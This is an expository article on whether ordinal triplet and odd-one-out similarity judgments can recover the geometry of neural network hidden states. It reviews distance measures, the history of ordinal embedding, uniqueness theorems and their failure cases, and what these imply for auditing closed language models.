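# Can ordinal similarity judgments alone reveal what a neural network represents?

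## What the question asks, and what counts as a representation

An ordinal similarity judgment ranks similarities without measuring them. For example, a person or a language model might judge "dog" to be closer to "wolf" than to "cat". Psychologists have used such judgments to study perception since at least the 1950s, and researchers now collect them from neural networks too. It is an open question how much these judgments alone can reveal about a network's internal organisation.

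The answer "wolf" can be written as one inequality, d(dog, wolf) < d(dog, cat), where d stands for distance. It does not specify how much closer wolf is, which may be slightly or by a factor of ten. The distance between wolf and cat could be anything that the other two distances allow. The answer also does not specify the respect in which dog and wolf are close. A respondent thinking of ancestry will choose the wolf, and one thinking of household pets will choose the cat.

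### Three forms of question

A question of this shape is a triplet. The anchor, here "dog", is the item that the respondent compares with the other two. In a quadruple comparison, the respondent judges which of two pairs is closer together, such as "dog" and "wolf" or "oak" and "pine". A triplet is therefore a quadruple comparison in which one item appears in both pairs. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, concentrate on triplets because people find them more natural. It is easier to judge whether red is more like purple or green than to judge whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish.

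In an odd-one-out judgment, the respondent sees three items, with no anchor, and picks the one least similar to the other two. If the items are dog, wolf and cat, a respondent who picks cat judges dog and wolf to be the closest pair. Two triplets follow: dog is closer to wolf than to cat, and wolf is closer to dog than to cat. The choice doesn't show whether cat is closer to dog or to wolf.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which compares 77 language models, treats the anchored and odd-one-out forms as equivalent versions of the same task, but they may not be equivalent for the respondent. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for modelling odd-one-out choices, suggests that a person given a reference item may focus on its most prominent feature and rank the candidates on that feature alone. Without a reference item, the person has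 to consider all three pairs. *VICE* acknowledges that this is speculation, but the possibility is a reason to check that answers from the two forms agree before pooling them.

### Hidden states and the distances between them

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers at each successive layer, and each list is the input's hidden state at that layer. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied eight language models with 28 to 42 layers and hidden states of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers.

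Suppose a layer holds just two numbers per item, (2, 1) for "dog", (6, 2) for "wolf" and (1, 3) for "cat". The Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, is √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.12 from dog to wolf and √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 from dog to cat. By this measure, dog is closer to cat than to wolf.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dog is now closer to wolf than to cat, since the similarity is (12 + 2) / (√5 × √40) ≈ 0.99 for dog and wolf and (2 + 3) / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.71 for dog and cat.

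Researchers often subtract the average hidden state from every item before taking the cosine, a step called mean-centring. Hidden states in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so raw cosines partly reflect a direction that all words share. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average over their 5,000-word vocabulary for this reason. In the toy example, the average is (3, 2), and subtracting it reverses the answer again.

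| Measure | Dog and wolf | Dog and cat | Closer to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 4.12 | 2.24 | cat |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.71 | wolf |
| Cosine similarity after mean-centring | −0.71 | 0.32 | cat |

The hidden states are the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of measure. The analyst must also choose which hidden state to use for "dog", because a language model produces a different one for each context in which the word appears. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted it in four ways: as an average over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, from a question about the word's meaning, and from the instructions for each of their two behavioural tasks. A statement about the distance between two words in a model is incomplete without the layer, the context and the measure.

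### Three meanings of "what the network represents"

The phrase can refer to the distances between hidden states at some layer, as in the toy example. It can also refer to the similarity scale the model uses when it answers a similarity question. That scale might follow the distances at one layer, combine several layers, or give extra weight to whatever the prompt's wording makes relevant. Or the phrase can refer to the features the network's computation depends on, meaning that changing them would change the output.

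Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the word "representation". In *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort existing usage into three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage also requires that the information serve the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could use. The retina's output, for instance, contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before a simple readout could extract the object's identity. The strictest usage requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state causally affects what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels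 and hold that each suits different research.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, combines these concerns in its conditions for representation. An internal state must carry information about a feature. The paper defines this as mutual information greater than zero, which means that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The system must also be able to use that information, and using it must enable the system's behaviour.

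Distances between hidden states count as representations only under the permissive usage. If a layer has different states for dog and wolf, it carries information that separates them, whether or not any later computation depends on the difference. The similarity scale behind a model's answers is an intermediate case. The model used the scale to produce those answers, but it may not use it when translating a text or writing code.

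The toy example shows that the distance between hidden states may not match how the network uses them. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first number of each hidden state by zero. Then only the second number affects the output, and it is 1 for dog, 2 for wolf and 3 for cat. Dog is now closer to wolf than to cat in the rest of the network's computation, although it was closer to cat by Euclidean distance.

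*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of the same gap in real brains and networks. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but they can predict how the person categorises it from only some of those regions. Language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and how accurately an analyst can decode a property does not necessarily track its importance for the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend showing that a network uses some information by removing or altering it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

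This problem also affects similarity measures. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features, one easy (linear) and one hard (nonlinear). It then compares networks trained on various combinations of features using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise similarities of the same items in two systems. Ideally, networks that share more of their function would score as more similar, but the results were sometimes surprising because RSA picks up biases in how strongly a network's activations express each feature.

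### Computed and prompted triplets

Anyone with access to a network's hidden states can work out triplets from the distances between them, without asking the network a question. These are computed triplets. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) computes them for 162 vision models. For any three object categories, the pair with the highest cosine similarity in a model's embedding counts as the similar pair, and the remaining item is the odd one out. The study then compares these choices with 4,578,093 odd-one-out judgments that people made about images of 1,854 kinds of object.

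A prompted triplet is one that the model itself answers in text. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* collected 35,000 from each of its 77 models, about 2.7 million in all. Schiekiera and colleagues instead showed the model a cue word with 16 candidates and asked it to select the two most related to the cue. Each chosen word is ranked as more related to the cue than each of the 14 rejected words, so a full trial yields 28 triplets with the cue as anchor.

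The two kinds of triplet bear on different meanings of "represents". Computed triplets concern only the distances between hidden states. They are in a sense redundant, because an analyst who can compute them already has the distances, but they are useful for testing how much of the original arrangement can be recovered from the order of the distances alone. Prompted triplets concern the scale behind the model's answers, and researchers have to establish by experiment whether that scale matches any layer's distances.

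The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and activations on its own servers, and outsiders send and receive text. Some attacks do reconstruct internal components of closed models, but Schiekiera and colleagues note that these typically assume access to the model's numerical scores for possible next words. Without those scores or the hidden states, an outsider can obtain only prompted triplets. With open-weight models, researchers can collect both prompted and computed triplets, which makes those models well suited to testing how far the prompted ones can stand in for the computed ones.

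### Where the method came from

The idea of recovering a map from order alone comes from the psychology of perception. Earlier methods of multidimensional scaling, which place items as points in space so that distances match dissimilarities, needed numerical dissimilarities. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Roger Shepard tried to do without them. According to Meulman's short history of the technique, *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, Shepard's program first reached a stable arrangement of points on 17 March 1961. In *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962), Shepard assumed only that the data were an unknown but fixed monotonic function of distance, meaning one that preserves order (or consistently reverses it).

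Joseph Kruskal, a colleague at the same laboratory, turned the procedure into a well-defined statistical problem. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (1964), he defined a measure of how badly the distances in a map depart from the order in the data, and computed the map that minimizes it. Both men worked from a ranking of all the pairs of items. The problem is now called ordinal embedding, and it also covers the case where the analyst has only a scattered set of triplets.

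Psychologists wanted such a method because they trusted people's rankings more than their ratings. Ellenberg and Jain point out that one person's 2 on a scale of 1 to 7 might be another person's 4. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, likewise argue that answers to triplets depend less than ratings do on how each observer converts a sensation into a number.

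Experiments mostly suggest that people judge more reliably when they compare items than when they give numbers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, some of whom gave numbers while others compared items two at a time. In a task about distances between cities, participants who judged which of two pairs lay further apart (a quadruple comparison) were wrong 17% of the time. When the researchers converted other participants' numerical estimates into the same comparisons, 46% were wrong. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though the difference in error rates was sometimes as small as two percentage points. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were also faster and more consistent for judging image captions.

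A comparison yields a single bit, whereas a score out of 100 can carry several, so comparisons work better than scores only when their errors are rare enough to make up the difference. Li, Malave and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments*, asked 90 people both to rate pairs of faces and to pick the most similar pair out of three. The picks predicted a person's own later answers better than the ratings did, but the two methods did about equally well at predicting one person's answers from other people's.

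All of this evidence comes from people. A single language model has no calibration problem between respondents, and these studies don't establish that it ranks more reliably than it rates. For closed models, the case for triplets has to rest on other grounds, mainly that anyone can ask a model for triplet judgments and that the theory of what they determine is well developed.

### Identifiability, and the path to an audit

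That theory depends on identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it, up to changes that no data of that kind could detect. In a simple example from Shah and colleagues, every item has a quality score and respondents say which of two items scores higher. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the comparisons, so even unlimited comparisons can identify the scores only up to a constant shift.

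Triplet judgments do not change under any similarity transformation, meaning a shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling of the whole set of points. Doubling all the numbers in the toy example raises the two Euclidean distances to 8.25 and 4.47, but dog is still closer to cat. A rotation changes no distances, yet it mixes the two numbers in each hidden state. Euclidean triplets therefore cannot reveal that the next layer depends on the second number and ignores the first. Whether other changes also go undetected depends on how many items there are and how they are spread out, and uniqueness theorems give the exact conditions.

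Identifiability concerns what unlimited data could settle. An auditor, who checks a model's properties on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public, has to support a practical claim with limited data. Suppose the auditor is checking whether a closed model that screens job applications associates nursing with women. The auditor starts with the model's answers to triplets about occupations and people. Ordinal embedding turns these answers into a map, a set of points whose distances agree with the answers as well as possible. The auditor then has to argue that the distances in the map resemble those between the model's hidden states, which nobody outside the developer can inspect. Even if they do, the claim about screening also requires evidence that the model relies on the association when it reads an application, and not only when someone asks it which words are alike.

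## What complete and error-free answers determine

The best data an auditor could collect would give a correct answer to every possible triplet. With n items, each can be the anchor for every pair of the others, so there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplets, or 485,100 for 100 items. To find out what these answers determine, theorists assume that the items are points in a space and that the distances between them determine every answer. They then ask whether any arrangement other than a similarity transformation of the true one could produce the same answers. If none could, the answers identify the true arrangement up to such a transformation.

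With a finite number of items, more than one arrangement nearly always fits the answers. Each answer is an inequality between two distances, and unless there are exact ties, the points can all move slightly without making any inequality false. The uniqueness theorems therefore concern the limit as more items fill a region, and they give conditions under which the room for movement shrinks to zero.

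### Distances from order on a line

On a line, a triplet shows which side of the midpoint between two items a third item is on. Suppose temperature words lie on a scale with "freezing" at 0, "lukewarm" at 0.55 and "boiling" at 1. Lukewarm is closer to boiling than to freezing, so it must lie above 0.5. The other two triplets add only that it lies between the two ends, so it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

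A fourth word, "chilly", is at 0.3. It is closer to freezing than to boiling, so it must lie below 0.5. Lukewarm is closer to chilly than to boiling, so it must lie below the midpoint between them, which is below 0.75. Adding chilly has halved the range of possible positions for lukewarm, although none of the answers contained a number. Each further word adds new midpoints, which narrow the possible positions of the words already on the scale.

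Ellenberg and Jain turn this observation into a guarantee. They measure how well the items cover the interval from 0 to 1 by α, the largest distance from any point in the interval to the nearest item. There is an item at each end, and neighbouring items are at most 2α apart. They compare the true positions with a second map, which can be any positions on the line that agree with all the triplets.

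If A is closer to B than to C, and C is closer to B than to A, then B lies between A and C. The triplets therefore fix the order of the items along the line, though not which end comes first. Shifting and rescaling the second map, and reversing it if necessary, puts its end items at 0 and 1 as well.

The first item above 1/2, here called the middle item, lies no higher than 1/2 + 2α because the gaps are at most 2α. It is closer to the item at 1 than to the item at 0. The same is true in the second map, so the middle item lies above 1/2 there too and is at most 2α below its true position.

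The quarter points follow in the same way. The midpoint between 0 and the middle item is at most 1/4 + α, so the first item above that midpoint, the quarter item, is at most 1/4 + 3α. In the second map, the quarter item must also lie above the midpoint between 0 and the middle item. The middle item is above 1/2 there, so the quarter item is above 1/4 and therefore at most 3α below its true position. The same reasoning applies to the item just above the midpoint between the middle item and 1.

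Another round of halving gives the eighths, with an allowance of 4.5α, and the next gives the sixteenths, with 5.75α. Each allowance is 2α more than the average of the previous two, so after k rounds it is at most 2kα. The allowance grows slowly because a midpoint averages the errors of its two endpoints instead of adding them.

The halving can stop after about log₂(1/α) rounds, when the reference points are no more than α apart. Every item then has a reference item a short way below it and must stay above that reference item in the second map, which limits how far down the item can have moved. The same argument from the other end limits how far up it can have moved. Every item in the second map therefore lies within 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) of its true position.

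| α | Fewest items that achieve it | Limit on the error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 501 | 2.3% |
| 0.0001 | 5,001 | 0.3% |

These are worst-case limits. A typical map of 51 items may be off by much less than 16%, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Why the limit cannot be much lower

Ellenberg and Jain also show that a better proof could not improve the guarantee by much. They construct a set of items that covers the interval well but whose items can still move without changing any triplet answer. On a line, a triplet answer changes only when an item crosses the midpoint between two others, so each item in such a set must lie some distance from the midpoints between the others.

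Sets with this property are known from number theory. Three whole numbers form an arithmetic progression when one lies exactly halfway between the other two, as in 3, 7, 11. The set 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 contains no such progression, so for any three of its members, twice one number minus the sum of the other two is a nonzero whole number, with an absolute value of at least 1. Dividing every member by the largest, M = 14, fits the set into the interval from 0 to 1 and lowers that minimum to 1/14. If every item then moves by less than a quarter of that, the quantity keeps its sign and no triplet answer changes.

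This small set covers the interval poorly because its gaps are wide. The mathematician Ronald Graham proved that much larger sets without progressions can have small gaps. In his sets, the largest gap k grows more slowly than any power of M. After division by M, α is about k/(2M), and each item can move by about 1/(4M), which is smaller than α by a factor of about 2k. That factor grows more slowly than any power of 1/α, so complete triplets on a line can leave an uncertainty almost as large as α.

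Shifting or rescaling the map cannot undo these movements. Ellenberg and Jain move two neighbouring items slightly apart, then do the same to another pair elsewhere on the line. To return both pairs to their original positions, a rescaling would have to shrink the line towards a point between the items in each pair, but it can shrink the line towards only one point.

### Shepard's argument for a filled space

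In two or more dimensions, the items have no sequence to start from. In 1966 Shepard avoided this difficulty by assuming that every point in the space is an item. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) sets out his reasoning.

Suppose a function moves every point without changing the answer to any triplet. Two points equally far from an anchor must remain equally far from it, because otherwise a tied triplet would gain a definite answer. The points at a given distance from an anchor form a sphere (in a plane, a circle), so the function turns every sphere into another sphere, centred on the anchor's new location.

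According to a classical theorem of geometry, the only functions that turn all spheres into spheres are similarity transformations and functions that include an inversion. An inversion exchanges the inside and outside of a chosen sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, a point at distance 2 from its centre moves to distance 1/2, and vice versa.

An inversion can change the answers to triplets. If three points lie on one ray from the centre, at distances 1/2, 1 and 2, the middle point is closer to the inner point than to the outer one. The inversion leaves the middle point in place and swaps the other two, which reverses the answer. Shepard could therefore rule out inversions, leaving only similarity transformations.

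Arias-Castro and colleagues note two gaps in the argument and close both with a different proof. Shepard tacitly assumed that the function reaches every point of the space, and the geometric theorem he cited covers only two and three dimensions. A larger limitation in practice is that no set of items fills a space, and the argument does not show how close a large but finite set comes to the ideal.

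### From quadruples to triplets

The finite version remained a conjecture for almost fifty years. Kleindessner and von Luxburg gave the first formal proof in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (2014). They assumed that the analyst knows the answer to every quadruple comparison, including those between two pairs with no item in common. For 100 items there are about 12.2 million quadruple comparisons, and only 4% of them are triplets. The result therefore left open whether triplets alone would be enough.

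Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that they are. His theorem concerns weakly isotonic functions, which give each item a new position without reversing any triplet. Whenever x is closer to y than to z, the new position of x must be at least as close to that of y as to that of z. The definition allows a strict inequality to become a tie because this can happen in the limit, as two distances approach each other. It also allows a function that moves every item to the same point, which counts as a degenerate similarity transformation with a scale of zero.

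The theorem places the items in a region of d-dimensional space that is bounded, connected and open, and requires them to be dense in that region. Any weakly isotonic function from the items into d-dimensional space is then a similarity transformation. The conditions have precise meanings:

- A bounded region has a finite extent.
- A connected region is in one piece.
- An open region leaves some room around each of its points in all d directions. This excludes items that lie only on a curve or a surface within the space.
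- The items are dense if every ball inside the region contains one, however small the ball. There must therefore be infinitely many items.

The analyst also has to know d, because the theorem compares the items only with other arrangements in the same number of dimensions.

The theorem only requires the function to preserve triplet comparisons among nearby items. A connected region can be covered by overlapping balls, and the similarity transformations on any two balls must match where they overlap. Comparisons between neighbours can therefore fix the distances between remote items, provided that the items between them are dense.

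### How the proof works

Arias-Castro begins by showing that items close together cannot end up far apart. Suppose two nearby items, x and x′, did end up far apart. Starting from x, choose a long chain of items in a straight line, with the first step longer than the distance from x to x′ and each later step slightly longer than the one before. Because the function respects triplets, every two items in the chain must be at least as far apart in the new arrangement as x and x′ are. A bounded arrangement has room for only a limited number of points that far apart. The closer x and x′ were originally, the longer the chain can be, and so the smaller their new distance must be.

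This makes the function continuous, so it extends from the items to every point of the region. The function also preserves isosceles triangles. If y and z are equally far from x, then a point slightly farther out than z is farther from x than y is, and it must not end up closer to x than y does in the new arrangement. As that point approaches z, continuity implies that z also ends up at least as far from x as y does. The same holds with y and z exchanged, so the two distances are equal.

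The next step recovers midpoints, as the halving argument did on a line. In a plane, any two points x and y are opposite tips of a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles that share a side. The function preserves isosceles triangles, so it also preserves equilateral ones, and x and y are again opposite tips of such a rhombus in the new arrangement. The point that was their midpoint is still equally far from the two ends of the shared side, so it lies on the line through x and y. It is also still equally far from x and y, so it is still their midpoint. In more dimensions, Arias-Castro replaces the triangles with regular simplexes, such as the tetrahedron, whose corners are all equally far apart.

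Once the function preserves midpoints, it also preserves quarter points, eighths and so on, and by continuity every point along a line segment. It therefore sends straight lines to straight lines and keeps evenly spaced points on them evenly spaced. The function must also keep equal distances equal. Doubling only the width of the arrangement would break this rule, because it would turn a circle into an ellipse, and some items that were equally far from the centre would no longer be. The function must therefore stretch every direction equally, which makes it a similarity transformation.

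If a neural network layer spreads its items twice as widely along one direction as along another, triplet comparisons of Euclidean distances can reveal the difference.

### Finite sets and scattered items

Arias-Castro then considers finite sets of items that gradually fill the region. Every bounded map that agrees with all their triplets approaches a similarity transformation of the true positions, with the largest error going to zero. He proves this for every part of the region that balls of some fixed size can reach without crossing its edge. Small enough balls reach all of a region with a smooth boundary, but they miss the corners of a square. With all the quadruple comparisons, the result holds for the whole region.

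Arias-Castro and colleagues later removed the requirements that the region be open and connected. In two or more dimensions, the items have to be dense only in some ball, and the rest can lie elsewhere, even in separate groups. The dense items act as landmarks for the others. Any two landmarks have a perpendicular bisector, the line (or, in higher dimensions, the flat surface) of points equally far from both. If we know which landmark an item is closer to, we know which side of the bisector it is on. Some bisector passes between any two candidate positions for the item, so at most one of them fits the answers.

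On a line, every midpoint between two landmarks lies within the landmarks' range, so no midpoint can separate two candidate positions that both lie beyond the last landmark. Two tight clusters on a line can therefore move far apart without changing a triplet. Above one dimension, this ambiguity disappears in the limit. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that each individual item approaches its correct position, but they do not prove that the largest error over all items goes to zero in this wider setting. They expect that a convergence rate could be established with much more work.

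### How quickly the error shrinks

In any dimension, α is a distance such that every point of the region is within α of an item. Arias-Castro proves that, given all the quadruple comparisons, the largest error is at most a constant times α. For triplets, he states a weaker bound, a constant times √α, without writing out the proof. He says he can obtain it by adapting the argument for quadruples, after adding a condition on the region's edge and resolving some complications.

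| Items | Comparisons | Limit on the error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line | All triplets | 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) | Proved, and close to the best possible |
| In d dimensions | All quadruples | A constant times α | Proved |
| In d dimensions | All triplets | A constant times √α | Stated without a full proof |

When α is 0.0001, √α is 0.01, so the two rates differ by a factor of 100. The argument by Kleindessner and von Luxburg also gives only √α on a line, where the halving argument improved on it, so a better rate may be possible in more dimensions too.

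Ellenberg and Jain give a lower bound on how much freedom the triplets leave. They scatter n items at random in a d-dimensional cube and count the triplets that are close to a tie. There are roughly n³ triplets, and the two distances in a given triplet differ by less than n^(−2.01) with probability about n^(−2.01). About n^(0.99) triplets are therefore near-ties, too few to involve all n items. So some item takes part in none of them and can move by about n^(−2.01) without changing any answer.

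For random items, α is roughly n^(−1/d), so a movement of about n^(−2) corresponds to α^(2d). With 10,000 items in a plane, and ignoring constants, α is about 0.01. The stated rate for triplets then allows errors of around 0.1, while the movement known to be possible is only about 0.00000001, so the largest possible error could be anywhere between the two.

Ellenberg and Jain have some evidence that it is nearer the lower figure. If every item moves in a random direction by more than about 1/n, the chance that every triplet answer stays the same falls exponentially with n. This is because each item has n − 1 distances to the others within a limited range, so two of those distances must be nearly equal, and a random movement easily reverses their order. In the example with 10,000 items, random errors much above 0.0001 would almost certainly change at least one triplet answer.

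But random movements may be a poor guide to the worst case, because the maps that agree with a given set of triplets could form a long, thin family that random movements would almost always miss. Ellenberg and Jain did not know whether this family is connected. Extending their number-theoretic construction to more dimensions would require dense sets of points without any nearly isosceles triangles, and they leave open how dense such sets can be.

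For neural networks, the number of dimensions is a more serious obstacle than the exact rate. No set of n items can bring α below a constant times n^(−1/d). Halving α therefore takes about 2^d times as many items, which is four times as many in a plane and about a thousand times in ten dimensions. For a million items in 20 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is about 0.5. Arias-Castro notes that his results treat the dimension as fixed and implicitly small.

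A language model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and no realistic vocabulary could densely fill a region of that space. The theorems are useful for such a model only if the chosen items vary in just a few directions, as the temperature words might. An analyst would have to show separately that the items vary this way.

### Items on a sphere

Many researchers compute triplets from cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and treats every item as a point on a sphere of radius 1. The squared distance between two such points is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so ranking items by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by closeness on the sphere.

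Arias-Castro's earlier theorems do not cover items on the surface of a sphere. The surface has no thickness, so the items are not dense in any open region of the surrounding space. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) prove uniqueness for the sphere in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*.

The theorem for complete triplets applies to a sphere in three or more dimensions. It requires the items to be dense in some open patch of the sphere, which can be small, and the other items can lie anywhere. As the number of items grows, any spherical map that agrees with all the triplets approaches a rotated or reflected copy of the true arrangement, unless it collapses to a single point. The theorem describes the limit for each item but gives no rate of convergence, and density is as hard to achieve on a high-dimensional sphere as in a high-dimensional region of flat space.

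Triplets on a sphere also determine the size of the arrangement, which they can't do in flat space. On a flat surface, six equilateral triangles fit around a point whatever their size. On a sphere, the corners of an equilateral triangle are wider than 60°, and they widen as the triangle grows. The proof by Coda and Arias-Castro uses the formula that the cosine of the side equals cos C / (1 − cos C), where C is the corner angle and the side is measured as an angle. Five triangles fit exactly around a point when their sides span about 63°, and four when they span 90°. When the items are dense, triplets determine which triangles are equilateral and how they fit together, and therefore how large they are.

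A circle is an exception because it has no such triangles. There, the items have to be dense in an open arc that contains a complete half-circle, including its endpoints. Coda and Arias-Castro show that a half-circle alone is not enough, because halving every item's angle leaves all the triplet answers unchanged. For instance, an item at 40° is closer to one at 0° than to one at 100°, and after the halving, the item at 20° is still closer to 0° than to 50°. Halving can change the answers once the items extend far enough around the circle, because the shortest path between two of them may then go through the part beyond the half-circle. Items at 0° and 350° are only 10° apart, but halving their angles would put them 175° apart.

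Cosine triplets lose the length of each hidden state, which Euclidean triplets retain. In the example with dog, wolf and cat, doubling the numbers for "wolf" from (6, 2) to (12, 4) increases the Euclidean distance between dog and wolf from 4.12 to 10.44. It changes no raw cosine similarity, so a perfect map from cosine triplets would not show the change.

### What remains free

When the conditions for Euclidean triplets hold, the triplets determine the ratio between any two distances. With enough other items around dog, wolf and cat, the complete set of answers would determine that wolf is 1.84 times as far from dog as cat is, and would also determine the angles of the triangle the three words form. No number of triplets can determine the arrangement's position, orientation, reflection or scale.

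The answers do not fix a map's position, so its origin is arbitrary. Raw cosine similarity depends on the origin, so an analyst cannot calculate it from a Euclidean map. The analyst can recover the cosine similarities of the mean-centred items, because shifting the map moves the items and their mean by the same amount.

The map's orientation is arbitrary, so its horizontal axis does not correspond to any particular entry of the hidden state. A label such as "size" or "danger" for that axis is the analyst's own interpretation. The map can also be reflected, so if colours form a ring, red, green and blue may equally well run clockwise or anticlockwise. To compare two models' maps, the analyst first has to rotate, reflect, shift and rescale one to fit the other as closely as possible.

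That rescaling removes any difference in overall size. If further training doubled every distance between a layer's hidden states, the maps from before and after would be identical.

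## When the same answers fit different geometries

The uniqueness theorems depend on several conditions. The items have to fill some part of a space, and on a line they must not leave a wide gap. The analyst has to know how many dimensions the space has and which measure of similarity produced the answers. When one of these conditions fails, maps with very different distances can fit every answer.

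### Two clusters on a line

Ellenberg and Jain show what a gap can do. They place half of the items between −0.1 and 0.1 on a line and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. They then add 1,000 to the position of every item in the right-hand cluster, and no triplet changes. For an anchor in the left-hand cluster, there are three cases:

- If the other two items are also on the left, nothing has moved.
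- If both are on the right, the anchor is closer to whichever is further left, and the shift does not alter their order.
- If there is one on each side, the anchor is at most 0.2 from the item on the left and at least 0.8 from the item on the right. The shift only widens the difference.

The same reasoning works for anchors on the right. This movement can be as large as we like without changing any triplet, whereas almost any random movement of the items would change at least one.

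On a line, triplets also leave the relative sizes of the clusters free. In this example, the animals spread out to five times their original width:

| Word | Original position | Position after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| yellow | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dog | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| wolf | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| horse | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Wolf is still closer to dog than to horse, because stretching a cluster multiplies all the distances inside it by the same number. Each colour still has dog as its nearest animal and horse as its furthest. Every animal is still closer to the other animals than to any colour, as long as the cluster is narrower than the gap.

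A quadruple comparison can detect the stretching. Before the stretching, dog and wolf are closer together (0.03) than red and orange (0.04). Afterwards, dog and wolf are further apart (0.15) than red and orange. As the number of items in each cluster grows, such comparisons match distances between animals to distances between colours more precisely, which narrows the possible relative sizes of the clusters.

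But even a complete set of quadruple comparisons does not determine the size of the gap between the colours and the animals. Moving the animals farther away adds the same amount to every distance between a colour and an animal, so the order of those distances stays the same. They also remain longer than any distance within a cluster.

Ellenberg and Jain apply the example to a vocabulary of colours and animals. People will reliably answer that red is more like blue than like bird. A map of all the words also has to put bird at some distance from red, perhaps ten times as far as blue, although no answer supports that number. Ellenberg and Jain conclude that the analyst has chosen the wrong kind of space. They suggest two separate intervals, one for each group, and think we should not even want to measure distances between the groups.

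That advice suits human concepts, since there may be no fact about how many times further red is from bird than from blue. But for a layer's hidden states, that ratio exists, and an auditor might want to know it. If a map shows two groups of occupations far apart, the auditor has to check whether any answers support that distance or whether the fitting program set it arbitrarily.

### Clusters in two or more dimensions

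In a plane, triplets do contain information about the gap, because a densely filled region fixes the position of any item outside it. The proof by Arias-Castro and colleagues resembles a surveyor's triangulation. It starts with a point inside the region and a line through that point at right angles to the direction of the outside item. Two items on this line, at equal distances on either side of the point, are equally far from the outside item. This tie shows that the outside item lies on a particular sight line through the point. A second point gives another sight line, and the two cross at the item. If all the items are on one line, both sight lines run along it and never cross at a single point.

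Triangulation works poorly over long distances. If the two chosen points are a distance w apart and the outside item is at a much greater distance D, a small error e in the angle between the sight lines causes an error of roughly eD²/w in the estimate of D. Suppose w is 0.2 and the answers determine the angle to within 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. The error is then about 0.05 for an item at distance 1, but about 5, or half the actual distance, for an item at distance 10.

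With a finite number of items, triplets generally contain no further information about the gap between two clusters once it exceeds some distance. An anchor far from the other cluster ranks that cluster's items by how far away they lie along the direction between the clusters. The clusters can then move further apart along the same line without changing any answer. The problem shown by the counterexample on a line can therefore also arise in practice with well-separated groups in any number of dimensions.

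Odd-one-out judgments give even less information. *Mathematical Foundations of Data Cohesion* (2023) points out that when groups are far enough apart, such judgments do not reflect the size of the distances within each group. It treats this as an advantage because its measure of grouping, cohesion, can then find similar structure in both tight and loose clusters.

Odd-one-out judgments also don't show how two such groups are rotated relative to each other. If the three items are red, dog and wolf, the odd one out is red, regardless of which animal is closer to it. If all three items are animals, the answer depends only on the distances between them. An analyst could therefore rotate, reflect or resize the animal group without changing any judgment, as long as the gap between the groups stays wider than either group. This is true for any number of dimensions and any number of items in each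 group. Anchored triplets contain more information, since a respondent has to say whether red is closer to dog or to wolf.

The remedy is to add items between the clusters. An added item helps determine the size of the gap only if some member of a cluster is closer to it than to another member of the same cluster. Otherwise, the answers place the item outside the cluster but don't limit how far outside. On a line, one word halfway between the colours and the animals would fail this test, so the analyst would need a chain of words that starts close to one of the clusters.

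### Too few items to fill the space

With few items, triplets determine little more than the order of the distances. The complete set of answers for dog, wolf and cat ranks the three sides of a triangle. In the earlier toy example, the sides are 2.24, 4.12 and 5.10, but a nearly equilateral triangle with sides of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 gives the same answers. Adding items narrows the range of geometries that fit, but the number of items required grows very quickly with the dimension.

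If every point in a d-dimensional unit cube must have an item within 0.1 of it in each coordinate, each item can cover only a cube of side 0.2 centered on it, with volume 0.2^d. Covering the unit cube therefore takes at least 5^d items. A regular grid with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in each coordinate achieves this minimum.

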